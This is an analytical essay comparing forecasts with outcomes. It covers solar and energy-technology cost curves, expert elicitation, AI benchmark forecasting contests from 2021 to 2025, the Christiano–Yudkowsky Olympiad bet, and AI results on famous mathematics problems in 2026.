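Moore's law, which chipmakers used in their roadmaps, also works as a general cost formula in which cost falls by the same percentage every year, however many units people buy. Suppose a solar panel starts at $100, and its cost falls 20 percent each time cumulative production doubles. If production doubles every three years, that is a fall of about 7.2 percent a year, and Moore's law and Wright's law both give $51 after nine years. If production instead doubles every eighteen months, Wright's law gives $26 after six doublings, while Moore's law still gives $51. Wright's law can account for a sales boom, but only if the forecaster predicts the boom.

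The forecaster also has to choose a learning rate. *How Are Future Energy Technology Costs Estimated?* (Gambhir, Green and colleagues, 2021) lists 13 studies of solar power, with learning rates from 10 to 47 percent and a mean of 23 percent. After five doublings, the cost would be 59 percent of the original at the lowest rate and 4 percent at the highest.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested these two formulas and four others on 62 products, including transistors, aluminium and beer. They fitted each formula to a product's data up to a past year, forecast its costs for later years and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. The two formulas give nearly the same forecasts when production grows exponentially, as it roughly did for almost every product.

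A formula that combined the two laws fitted the past well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it. Among the remaining formulas, errors varied about ten times more between products than between formulas. Errors also grew with the length of the forecast. For electricity from household solar panels, the Moore's law forecast was 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 it was 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents, so the top of the range was more than 27 times the bottom.

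### Experts against formulas

In an expert elicitation, researchers ask specialists how likely different future costs are. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compares such forecasts with those from four methods based on Wright's or Moore's law. It covers six technologies that had both expert forecasts and later prices. CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs* lists them as nuclear power, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolyser (a machine that splits water to make hydrogen). Meng, Way and colleagues applied the four methods to the data available in various past years, then compared all the forecasts with costs in 2019, at most ten years later.

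The formulas' ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and their middle estimates were closer for five of the six technologies. But both the experts' and the formulas' middle forecasts were higher than the actual 2019 costs for five of the six technologies, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*.

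The formulas were less wrong than the experts, but they also usually forecast too little progress, so missing routes are probably not the only reason the experts' forecasts were too low. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause of the shared error was a change across the whole energy sector, driven by policies and by social and market forces. Neither a list of engineering steps nor an old trend line would include such a change.

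Six related technologies over one decade are not much evidence, and CMCC reports that the researchers warned against concluding that formulas beat experts in general. Onshore wind is one reason to take the warning seriously. Its cost fell by roughly a third between 2014 and 2019, more than wind specialists had expected in 2015 even in a scenario they gave a 10 percent chance. The long-run learning rate for wind was 10 to 20 percent, but the rate over those five years was 35 to 46 percent. A forecast that extended the old rate would have been off by about as much as the specialists' forecast was.

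### Solar costs from 2010 to 2020

The largest errors came from integrated assessment models, which represent the economy, energy use and climate together and inform the reports of the UN's climate panel. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) collected 2,905 projections by nine modelling teams of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall from 2010 to 2020. The projections averaged 2.6 percent a year and were all below 6 percent, but the cost actually fell by 15 percent a year.

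The table converts these rates into costs and dates, assuming real cost fell steadily. The long-run trend is the roughly 10 percent a year that Way and colleagues give for the past several decades.

| Assumed yearly fall | Cost in 2020 (2010 = 100) | Signed error for reaching that cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6%, the average projection | 77 | about +8 years |
| 6%, faster than any projection | 54 | about +6 years |
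| 10%, the long-run trend | 35 | about +3.5 years |
| 15%, what happened | 20 | 0 |

The trend line was also late, but by less than half as much as the average projection. Hindsight helps it a little, because the long-run rate includes the fast progress after 2010. A forecaster at the time would also have seen panel prices rising because materials had become more expensive. Nagy and colleagues note that industry experts expected this rise to be short-lived, which it was.

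Modelling teams call their results projections rather than forecasts because each depends on a scenario, such as a particular climate policy. That defence is weaker here because the actual rate fell outside the range of the scenarios. According to Way and colleagues, a forecast published in 2010 using Wright's law came far closer to the 2020 cost than any of the models did. This is important evidence because most tests of these formulas are done after the outcome is known.

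Many of the models also used Wright's law, but with added limits, such as a floor cost below which the modelled cost could not fall. Modellers added the limits because these models calculate the cheapest mix of technologies, often assuming perfect knowledge of future prices, and without limits the results would have solar panels installed faster than anyone could build them. But real costs repeatedly fell below the floors, and Way and colleagues know of no evidence that supports using them. A floor works much like the visible-path requirement, since it replaces a measured trend with somebody's judgement of how cheap a panel could get.

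The gap has since narrowed. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, compared their own forecasts with about 570 scenarios from 13 models. For solar, 85 percent of the scenarios still had costs above the paper's middle forecast, and several assumed less solar capacity in 2040 than the world already has. Many scenarios also started from outdated, overly high costs. Once they corrected these starting costs, most scenarios agreed well with the middle forecast.

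Their forecast for wind also has a floor. Wind turbines have become about 4 percent cheaper each year, but the other costs of a wind farm, such as installation, haven't fallen in almost three decades, perhaps because bigger turbines are harder to put up. If that continues, the total cost can't fall much below $35 per megawatt-hour. For solar, both the panels and the other costs have fallen about 12 percent a year since 1990. The wind floor is based on measured costs rather than a guess about what engineers can do, so it is easier to defend than the old floors. It also shows that looking at the parts of a technology can improve a trend line.

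Researchers disagree about whether the fall in solar costs was foreseeable. Baumgärtner and Farmer write that in hindsight it was predictable from past trends, and that the few people who predicted it got little attention. *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (2026) doesn't treat the outcome as foreseeable, and argues that the mistake was to give the projections so much authority. For solar, Baumgärtner and Farmer's view seems stronger, since decades of data pointed the right way and somebody published a good forecast. But Farmer co-wrote three of the studies described here and Way co-wrote two, so the people who developed the formulas also did much of the testing.

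### Why lists of improvements give high costs

Engineers estimate future costs from the bottom up by splitting a product into parts, such as materials, equipment and financing, and asking how much cheaper each could become. Gambhir and colleagues warn that describing a technology by the parts of its current design can rule out a radical redesign before anyone considers it.

Leaving out smaller improvements can also make a cost forecast too high. Suppose an engineer in 2010 could name four improvements to solar systems (better efficiency, cheaper materials, larger factories and less waste) and expected each to cut the cost by 10 percent over the decade. Together they would cut it by 34 percent. The cost actually fell by 80 percent, which would take about fifteen improvements of that size. Even if the engineer had judged all four correctly, the forecast cost would have been far too high, because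 it included no savings from improvements that nobody had named.

Expert elicitations often left out the effect of deployment on cost. Gambhir and colleagues discuss 13 studies that related future costs to research funding but not to the number of units installed. Energy from solar panels had been growing by about 44 percent a year. At that pace, production doubles a little over five times in a decade, and at the mean learning rate of 23 percent per doubling, the cost falls to about a quarter of its starting level. The actual cost in 2020 was close to that, at a fifth of its starting level, although a forecaster would have had to assume that the growth would continue.

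Some experts may also have kept their real expectations to themselves. In Quartz's *Is solar power getting cheaper*, Gambhir says that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they forecast an 80 percent fall in costs over ten years, which is almost exactly what happened with solar.

Experts seem to do better when researchers ask them about a technology's characteristics. In *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2024), experts rated how complex each part of a technology was and how much builders had to adapt it to each site. The researchers then matched those ratings with the learning rates of similar technologies. When they checked the method on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power (mirrors that heat a fluid), 83 to 100 percent of the projected cost range overlapped with actual costs. The researchers already knew those costs,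 so the method still needs a test on costs that aren't yet known.

### Nuclear power

Nuclear power grew in the 1970s about as fast as solar power did later, but its costs rose while solar's fell. Gambhir and colleagues say that forecasters in the 2010s overestimated how much cheaper nuclear power would become and underestimated how much cheaper offshore wind would become. A bottom-up estimate leaves out both unforeseen improvements and unforeseen problems. The unforeseen improvements were larger than the unforeseen problems for solar panels, but smaller for reactors.

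Wright's law would not have prevented this error automatically. A forecaster who assumed a typical learning rate of 20 percent would have predicted that reactors would get cheaper with every doubling of cumulative production, while one who fitted the formula to the reactors' own costs would have correctly predicted rising costs. The advantage of a trend line here comes from using the technology's own record, which a new technology doesn't have.

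Nuclear power is also more typical than solar. Way and colleagues write that the costs of most technologies have stayed roughly constant after inflation, and that only a few improve exponentially. Capturing carbon dioxide and storing it underground is no cheaper after fifty years of commercial use. Technologies that improve quickly tend to be small and mass-produced, and Gambhir and colleagues cite research in which learning rates fall as unit size grows. A solar panel manufacturer can try a new idea on the next batch, whereas a reactor builder may have to wait years for its next project.

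This difference still appears in forecasts for 2030. Meng and colleagues found that the formulas forecast lower costs than the experts did for small, modular technologies and higher costs for large ones. If the formulas are right again, experts are underestimating fast progress and overestimating slow progress.

### How often long-range forecasts come true

Energy costs are a narrow test, so tallies of forecasts about all kinds of technology are also useful. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, report a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues that scored forecasts that named the year an event would happen. A forecast succeeded if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast period on either side of the predicted year, so a forecast made in 2000 for 2010 had to come true between 2007 and 2013. Of forecasts up to ten years ahead,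 38 to 39 percent succeeded, but only 14 percent of longer ones did.

Kott and Perconti got a much higher score for 81 predictions about ground warfare in 2020, which they took from five sources published in the 1990s, one of them a novel. Between four and ten senior US Army scientists marked each prediction from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average was 0.76. Predictions about sensors, communications and other information technology averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65.

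Much of the difference between 14 percent and 0.76 probably comes from the scoring. The Army scientists Kott and Perconti counted a technology as available if any country had demonstrated a complete system, sold one or used one experimentally by 2020. A technology that arrived in 2005 therefore counted as a success, although it could have been far too early under the other rule. They also removed the forecasters' caveats and left out statements too vague to judge. The two studies agree better if forecasters are fairly good at predicting what will exist in twenty years but poor at predicting when it will arrive.

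Neither tally, as Kott and Perconti present it, shows whether the errors leaned towards early or late. They also did not try to count technologies that appeared without anyone predicting them. They regard this as a serious gap, because a country that fails to foresee an important weapon may face a "catastrophic surprise". Their 0.76 therefore measures how often listed technologies arrive and does not account for those the lists left out.

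Albright (2002) also found that forecasts were more accurate for information technology. Of the forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000, about 80 percent of those on computing and communications were right, compared with fewer than half in other fields. Albright suggested that forecasters in 1967 could already see steady trends in computing. If so, the experts did well partly because they were extending those trends themselves.

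### Smooth curves and jumps

These studies are good evidence that experts and modellers can underpredict steady progress, at least for mass-produced energy technology. They are much weaker evidence about jumps. In 2020 solar costs were about 5 years ahead of a trend of falling 10 percent a year, which is less than the 10 years that AI Impacts requires for a substantial discontinuity. Against the average projection of a 2.6 percent annual fall, they were more than 50 years ahead. Anyone relying on the models would have thought that solar power had jumped, when its costs had only fallen somewhat faster than usual.

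Data selection also excludes jumps. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten years of unbroken cost and production figures for each product, in a constant unit. A first atomic bomb or a new superconductor has no such record. Nor does a product that failed and disappeared, so the database over-represents technologies that kept selling. The closest match in AI is the price of a fixed amount of computing. A forecaster could reasonably extend that price trend, but it would not show which new abilities cheaper computing would make possible. Way and colleagues similarly write that costs can be predictable even if the particular innovations behind them are not.

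*From Sputnik to Starship* finds that the cost of launching a kilogram into orbit has followed Wright's law closely, but that the rate of improvement increased around 2010. A forecaster who fitted the curve in 2009 would have overestimated later launch costs. The paper's central forecast is that the cost will fall from about $3,800 per kilogram to $300 by 2040, assuming the weight sent into orbit keeps growing as it has since 2010. Chip experts made a similar assumption about memory cells in 2009 and 2011, and it proved too optimistic.

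## Forecasting contests on AI benchmarks, 2021 to 2025

Benchmark scores are AI's nearest equivalent to solar panel prices. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with an objective way of grading the answers. Researchers can run every new model on the same problems, so a forecaster can predict the best score on a given date and anyone can check the prediction later. Several groups have run such contests, and some also collected the forecasters' reasons. Those reasons are the closest available evidence on whether the visible-path requirement makes people predict AI progress too late.

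### MATH and MMLU

The first contest used two benchmarks that were very hard for the models of the time. MATH contains problems from high-school mathematics contests, which the model must solve without answer options. MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects, up to postgraduate level. According to *Language models surprised us* (Cotra, 2023), GPT-3 started at 44 percent on MMLU, where guessing would give 25, and the best model started at about 7 percent on MATH. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* noted that scores rose very slowly as models grew, and that if this continued, researchers would need better algorithms as well as larger models.

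In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, the Berkeley professor whose group had created both tests, invited professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best score on each test on 30 June of each of the next four years. He also included a benchmark for recognising actions in short videos and a robustness benchmark, which tests whether a model can recognise small images altered to fool it. Each question carried $5,000 in prizes.

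By the end of June 2022, the best MATH score was 50.3 percent. The forecasters had predicted 12.7 percent and thought anything above 20 percent extremely unlikely. The best MMLU score was 68 percent, also far above the range they considered plausible, compared with a forecast of 57 percent. Progress on video was somewhat faster than forecast, while the robustness score was somewhat lower.

The size of the MATH error was partly luck. Almost all of the gain came from one paper, on the Minerva model, which appeared on 29 June, a day before the deadline. Until then the best published score was about 7 percent, although the paper mentions an unpublished result of around 20 percent. If the question had closed two days earlier, the same forecast of 12.7 percent would have been too high.

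But the longer-range forecasts were also wrong, and a day's difference can't explain those errors. The Hypermind forecasters expected 52 percent on MATH in June 2025, so their signed error for reaching 50 percent was about plus three years. Even that forecast was higher than Steinhardt had expected, and he wasn't sure his own range would have included 50 percent. He also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, about $2,500 to forecast MATH scores in 2026, and they gave only about a one in four chance of a score above 50. In a 2021 forecast for Steinhardt, Alexander Wei, who later worked on OpenAI's mathematics models, predicted 30 percent by July 2025 and thought everyone else was too optimistic, according to *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025).

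Some of this pessimism seems to come from requiring a visible path to progress. When Steinhardt's group released the MATH benchmark, at least one person told them it was pointless because it was so far beyond what machine learning could do. Extending the trend would not have helped much, because it was nearly flat. A better clue was that little had been tried. The known scores came from GPT-2 with extra training and GPT-3 given a few examples, without the later technique of getting a model to reason step by step. A base rate from earlier benchmarks would also have helped. Scores on LAMBADA, an earlier language test, rose from 7.3 to 49 percent within a year of its release.

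The problems may also have looked harder than they were. The students who took MATH scored between 40 and 90 percent, but they had an hour for twenty problems and had to calculate by hand. Matthew Barnett, commenting on Cotra's post, looked through the problems and concluded that many, perhaps most, needed only standard methods.

### A small roadmap for 2023

In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023, with his reasoning. For the MATH benchmark, he looked at overall trends, listed possible improvements, and estimated how many points each might add. The list was a small roadmap-based forecast. He wrote that a combined gain of 14 points was easy to imagine.

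The score rose from 50.3 to 69.6 percent. Most of the listed improvements happened, although Steinhardt had expected only some of them to. He had also overlooked that larger models are usually trained on more data, which helps too. However, he hadn't considered that a new record-holder might be worse than the old one in some respects. The 2023 model trained on only 1.5 billion tokens (fragments of words) of mathematics, compared with Minerva's 26 billion. In this one case, the list alone would have given too low a forecast, and also drawing on the trends raised his final forecast to slightly above the actual score.

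On MMLU, GPT-4 reached 86.4 percent, slightly above Steinhardt's median forecast. Hypermind's forecasters were far off for a second year. Their median was 72.5 percent, although Steinhardt estimated that combining two published methods would give 74.2 percent. Some of the best evidence was private, as it had been with the atomic bomb. One participant in the contest had learned GPT-4's score months before the public and did not forecast on that question.

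Researchers weren't reliably better than professional forecasters on less formal questions. Cotra describes two surveys of machine-learning experts by Katja Grace of AI Impacts. In 2016, the experts thought AI would be able to write simple Python sorting programs in about 2026. It could do so in 2021, so the forecast had a signed error of plus five years. Their forecasts for games and robotics were too early. In mid-2022, they thought AI was years away from being able to write a high-school history essay, but ChatGPT could do so within months.

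### Metaculus's tournament

Starting in 2019, Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, ran a larger tournament for the funder Open Philanthropy. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had clear answers. Overall, the forecasts were not systematically too high or too low, but users underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures, though this could be due to chance.

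This is a useful check on the idea that forecasters are simply too cautious about AI. The computing result is less relevant than it sounds, because many of those questions concerned the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Counts of papers over six months depend heavily on when conferences take place. The benchmark questions are closer to AI capability, and on those, forecasters tended to predict too little progress.

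Metaculus's AI forecasts also scored low, averaging 0.7 compared with about 2.2 for all its questions with numerical answers. Higher scores are better, and spreading probability evenly over the possible answers scores zero. Forecasts in an earlier, smaller Metaculus series, which included top forecasters and AI safety experts, showed no lean toward over- or underpredicting progress on 34 questions.

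### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast questions about AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics. They worked alone and then in teams, and earned rewards for accuracy and persuasive arguments. ChatGPT came out a month after the contest ended. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, including four about AI tests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

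| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A single unlikely result like the medal doesn't prove much, as with Fermi's 10 percent estimate for uranium. Four results in the upper part of the range are harder to attribute to chance, though the forecasting errors aren't independent. The same few companies' language models produced the progress on all four, so anyone who underestimated those models would have forecast too low on all of them.

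The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. For 2024, the superforecasters' median forecast for the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000. So neither group was cautious about technology in general. They underestimated progress in software and overestimated it for equipment that has to be built and installed, which is the pattern to expect if the routes that roadmaps omit matter most where new approaches are easy to try.

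Individual participants did no better than two simple rules, one that assumes nothing changes and one that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it didn't beat the trend either. This is some evidence for trend extrapolation, but the result covers all 38 questions, many of them about slow-moving quantities or disasters that didn't happen, so it doesn't show that a trend line would have done better on the four AI rows.

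### What the teams wrote

*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) collects the teams' summaries of their members' arguments about advanced AI. The main question defined advanced AI as a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test against hostile questioners, answer expert questions, solve job-interview programming problems and quickly learn a difficult Atari game. The superforecasters' median date for such a system was 2060, and the AI experts' was 2046.

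Teams that favoured later dates often argued that current methods would not be enough. One wrote that "current AI research is a dead end for AGI" and that something better than deep learning was needed. Another thought a general system would require at least one paradigm change, and added that the timing of scientific breakthroughs is hard to predict. This reasoning is very close to the visible-path requirement. But if breakthroughs are unpredictable, needing one is a reason for a wider range of dates, and only partly a reason for a later date.

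Others forecast late dates based on past experience. One team described its disagreement as a choice between extrapolating from the last year or two and taking a longer view, in which AI had existed for about 75 years and had disappointed many optimists. The longer view is a reasonable base rate to consult. The teams that expected advanced AI sooner pointed to recent models and to milestones reached earlier than forecast. One team wrote that most of its members might "drastically underestimate" near-future progress.

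These arguments are suggestive, because the superforecasters gave both later dates for advanced AI and lower odds for the benchmark results. But the arguments come from teams, not individuals, and concern a question that is still open, so nobody can match a written reason with a particular forecasting error. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of argument barely changed either side's views on long-run threats.

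The teams also forecast spending. Cotra reports that both groups expected the most expensive AI training run of 2030 to cost only $100 to $180 million. Teams with low forecasts argued that costs had been steady at around $10 million and that recent growth couldn't last. Cotra expected a run to cost over a billion dollars by 2025. Missing a technical route doesn't explain this error, because a company can spend more money without a new idea.

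### The odds on an Olympiad gold

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives school students six problems over two days, and each answer is a written proof that can run to several pages. In November 2021 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, argued about when an AI would win a gold medal. Christiano expects progress to be continuous in fields where many people are already working, while Yudkowsky thinks the future is much harder to predict. They wanted a question on which they disagreed and that would be settled before anything drastic happened.

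Christiano had started lower and raised his odds after reading ten years of problems. He judged that a very impressive theorem-proving program would have had no real chance of gold in four of the years, a difficult but possible task in four, and a plausible one in two. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) he put the chance of gold at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025 at 8 percent, and the chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at 4 percent. Yudkowsky gave gold at least 16 percent. Christiano then worked out how much credit each should get, treating Yudkowsky's figure as exactly 16 percent:

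credit to Yudkowsky if an AI wins gold = log₂(0.16 ÷ 0.08) = 1 bit

credit to Christiano if none does = log₂(0.92 ÷ 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits

One bit means that an observer who trusted them equally would now trust Yudkowsky twice as much. Christiano later softened this claim because neither had thought about the question for long. He had said in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of a hard takeoff (a sudden, very fast rise in AI capability) from 30 to 50 percent. He also thought the bet was weak evidence about extending trends, since Olympiad results had almost no trend to extend.

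A reader who had won a silver medal in 2016 thought gold was much easier than solving the hardest problem. The reader argued that programs could probably already solve most geometry problems, and that progress on programming tasks suggested they would solve easy combinatorics problems by 2024. In a lucky year, an AI would then need only one or two more problems of medium difficulty. Seeing this path made the reader more optimistic than Christiano, who was less optimistic because he correctly judged how difficult the hardest problems were.

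In July 2025, experimental language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six Olympiad problems and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold. Christiano conceded. Neither man had thought gold likely, though Yudkowsky had given it about twice the probability Christiano had, and this was only one question. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* reports that OpenAI described its model as general-purpose, with no special training for the Olympiad, which doesn't fit the reader's path through specialised solvers.

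### How much the medal showed

A few weeks later *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, argued that the medal revealed little new ability. It used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the American team. The models solved the five problems rated between 5 and 25 and failed the one rated 50. An Olympiad normally has two hard problems, but the 2025 contest had only one, which was among the three hardest since 2000. Google's system had already solved a problem rated 30 from a similar American contest in the spring, and Google's specialised program AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 at the 2024 Olympiad.

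Epoch AI thought the real gain was in reliability. The models had one attempt at each problem and produced five proofs without a gap, in ordinary language that a computer can't check automatically. Epoch AI had also been cautious before the contest, warning in *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* that even a gold for AlphaProof might mean nothing if the problems called for little creativity.

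The argument is convincing as a comparison of July 2025 with the spring of 2025, but it is much less informative about forecasts from 2022, when the best models were solving half the problems in MATH. The abilities behind the medal had built up over three years, so it surprised the forecasters without being much of a jump. An exam with the usual two hard problems might well have delayed the medal, and Christiano's 4 percent for the hardest problem looks reasonable, at least for 2025. The forecasters who gave gold a few percent chance were partly unlucky with the exam, but they had also badly underestimated the systems.

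### Forecasts for the end of 2025

By the end of 2024, people who followed AI closely had learned to expect fast progress. The AI Digest website asked 421 of them to predict AI benchmark scores at the end of 2025. Most worked in AI or had studied it, usually for five years or less, and half expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI analysed the results. The starting scores below include those of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI announced while the survey was open.

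| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges that held the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; a human expert scores 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |

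The last column shows how often respondents' 80 percent ranges contained the result. The five figures average 81 percent, almost exactly the 80 percent expected if the ranges were well calibrated. On this evidence, people who expect rapid progress can forecast benchmarks a year ahead fairly well. Their larger misses were underestimates, with two results well above the median forecast and only one somewhat below it. Those who expected human-level AI before 2030 predicted higher scores than the rest but were no more accurate.

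The Cybench forecast was the worst miss, at 20 points too low. Epoch AI guesses at two causes, based on explanations from a few dozen respondents. Some wrote about how hard the test looked and did not extend its existing trend. Others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores because they might attract scrutiny. The first cause is the clearest case in these contests of forecasters relying on an impression of difficulty instead of a measurement. But the evidence for it is a small number of comments and one analyst's reading of them, and the expectation that companies would withhold high scores would have lowered the forecasts even if everyone had judged the capability correctly.

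Following the trend also caused errors. On SWE-Bench Verified, some forecasters argued that scores usually rise fast once they start to climb, and expected them to approach the limit of about 90 percent, but progress stalled at 81 percent. On FrontierMath, forecasts made before o3 were too low and those made after it were too high. The score had risen from 2 to about 25 percent within a month or so of the test's release, and forecasters seem to have expected that pace to continue.

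The survey's forecasts were less accurate outside the benchmarks. Respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but they were earning $30.4 billion. The survey had given respondents an outdated starting figure, but even tripling the correct figure would have produced only $19 billion. Respondents also gave a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did.

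Under OpenAI's rules, a model could earn the high rating either by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by giving someone with only basic training real help in making a known kind of weapon. Thirty percent was not an unreasonable forecast, but the written arguments concentrated on the first, harder route. Many respondents argued that truly new threats would be difficult, and they seem to have been right. They gave too little weight to help for beginners, which is how the rating rose.

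Cotra came third in the survey. On the blog Planned Obsolescence she describes her forecasts as somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. Her forecasts for 2026 held up less well. She made them in mid-January, and by early March her estimate of how long a software task AI could complete already looked too low. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) she also revisits her prediction that no AI would get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After AI had proved dozens of theorems within weeks, she thought she had been wrong, but on checking found the case less clear than she had assumed.

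## AI in mathematics, 2025 to 2026

Gifted teenagers can solve Olympiad problems in a few hours, so the gold medals AI won in 2025 didn't show how it would do on unsolved problems. In April 2025 DARPA announced a programme to speed up research mathematics with AI. Over the following months, several groups of forecasters gave dates or probabilities for the most famous open problems. By late November 2026 AI systems had solved two of those problems, years earlier than most of the forecasts implied.

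### What DARPA asked for

The expMath programme lasts 36 months, and DARPA told bidders to budget from 1 January 2026. DARPA blamed the slow pace of mathematics on two kinds of manual work: breaking a theorem into lemmas, smaller statements that together prove it, and proving each lemma, often after several failed attempts. It therefore wanted software that proposes useful lemmas, and software that translates in both directions between ordinary mathematical writing and a proof-checking language such as Lean, in which a computer verifies every step.

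Under DARPA's plan, evaluators would remove one or more lemmas from a paper and see whether a system could work out what was missing, prove it in Lean and explain the proof in ordinary language. The target is to succeed on 90 percent of test problems in a hundredth of the time a graduate student needs by hand. DARPA wanted tests in three fields and attached a famous problem to each: the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move; the Riemann hypothesis; and P versus NP, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check.

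DARPA also wrote that the necessary advances "go beyond statistical approaches in current language models", and it criticised technology companies for neglecting abstraction, the skill of finding general ideas that carry over from one problem to the next. This is close to the visible-path requirement, because DARPA named an ingredient that AI lacked and expected serious progress to depend on it. Bidders could still use any approach, and DARPA's suggestions included language models that call other programs.

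### Two of the three problems

DARPA chose 13 university teams on 21 March 2026, according to UCLA Samueli's *UCLA Team Awarded $5 Million DARPA Contract to Develop AI for Math* (2026). The UCLA team, which includes the Fields medallist Terence Tao, has three years to combine language models with symbolic methods.

Less than six months later, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a proof that fluid motion under these equations can develop a singularity, a point where the smooth solution breaks down, in finite time. Clay accepts answers in four forms, and OpenAI proved the two in which smooth solutions can break down, for a fluid pushed by a smooth outside force. Three days later, Clay called the problem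 "apparently" settled, according to MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems*. Clay has not awarded the prize, because its rules require a solution to have been in print for two years.

The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that on 1 September, after rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, OpenAI set a new internal model to work on all six that were still open. It began with about 100 agents and went up to 10,000, which worked for about 88 hours. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown. So even the people who knew the model best would have underpredicted the result a week before it came.

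On 6 October OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts from the same line of work. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that they form 372 groups of results and that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, or roughly one group for every eleven problems. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most came from a single prompt to a single agent.

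The share of problems solved could show whether progress jumped, but only if compared with at least two earlier shares, and nobody has published any for this list. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* lists OpenAI's previous releases as one result in May and ten on 1 August. The apparent jump from ten to hundreds in about two months partly reflects OpenAI's effort, because the company decided how many problems to try and when to publish. OpenAI could test whether progress jumped by giving its older models the same 4,000 problems and prompts.

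The Riemann hypothesis came next. On 20 November Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released the proof he had found with Claude as a Lean library of about 17 million lines. Volunteers checked it within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four things they confirmed:

- The statement in Lean's mathematics library really is the Riemann hypothesis.
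- The code runs without errors.
- It proves exactly that statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
- Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accept the proof.

Two of those checkers come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof. A bug in a checker could otherwise let one through, a worry the computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised on the day of the release. But he also observed, in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), that nobody had yet needed to retract an AI result that came with a Lean proof, while several without one had failed.

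DARPA named its three problems in April 2025, before AI had solved any of them, so it did not pick them because AI happened to be good at them. AI solved two of the three within the programme's first year, and P versus NP is still open. Yudkowsky, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), makes a similar point about the Riemann hypothesis. Before that proof, a sceptic could reasonably ask whether the famous problems AI was solving were unusually easy for it, but people had been naming the Riemann hypothesis as the test for decades.

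### What forecasters expected

The most careful forecasts came from the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). LEAP asked experts for the probability that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially assist in solving one, by 2027, 2030 and 2040. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts answered between 18 August and 15 September 2025, a year before the Navier–Stokes proof. Only 120 of them were computer scientists or worked in industry. The rest were economists or policy researchers, so the median doesn't reflect only the views of people who build AI.

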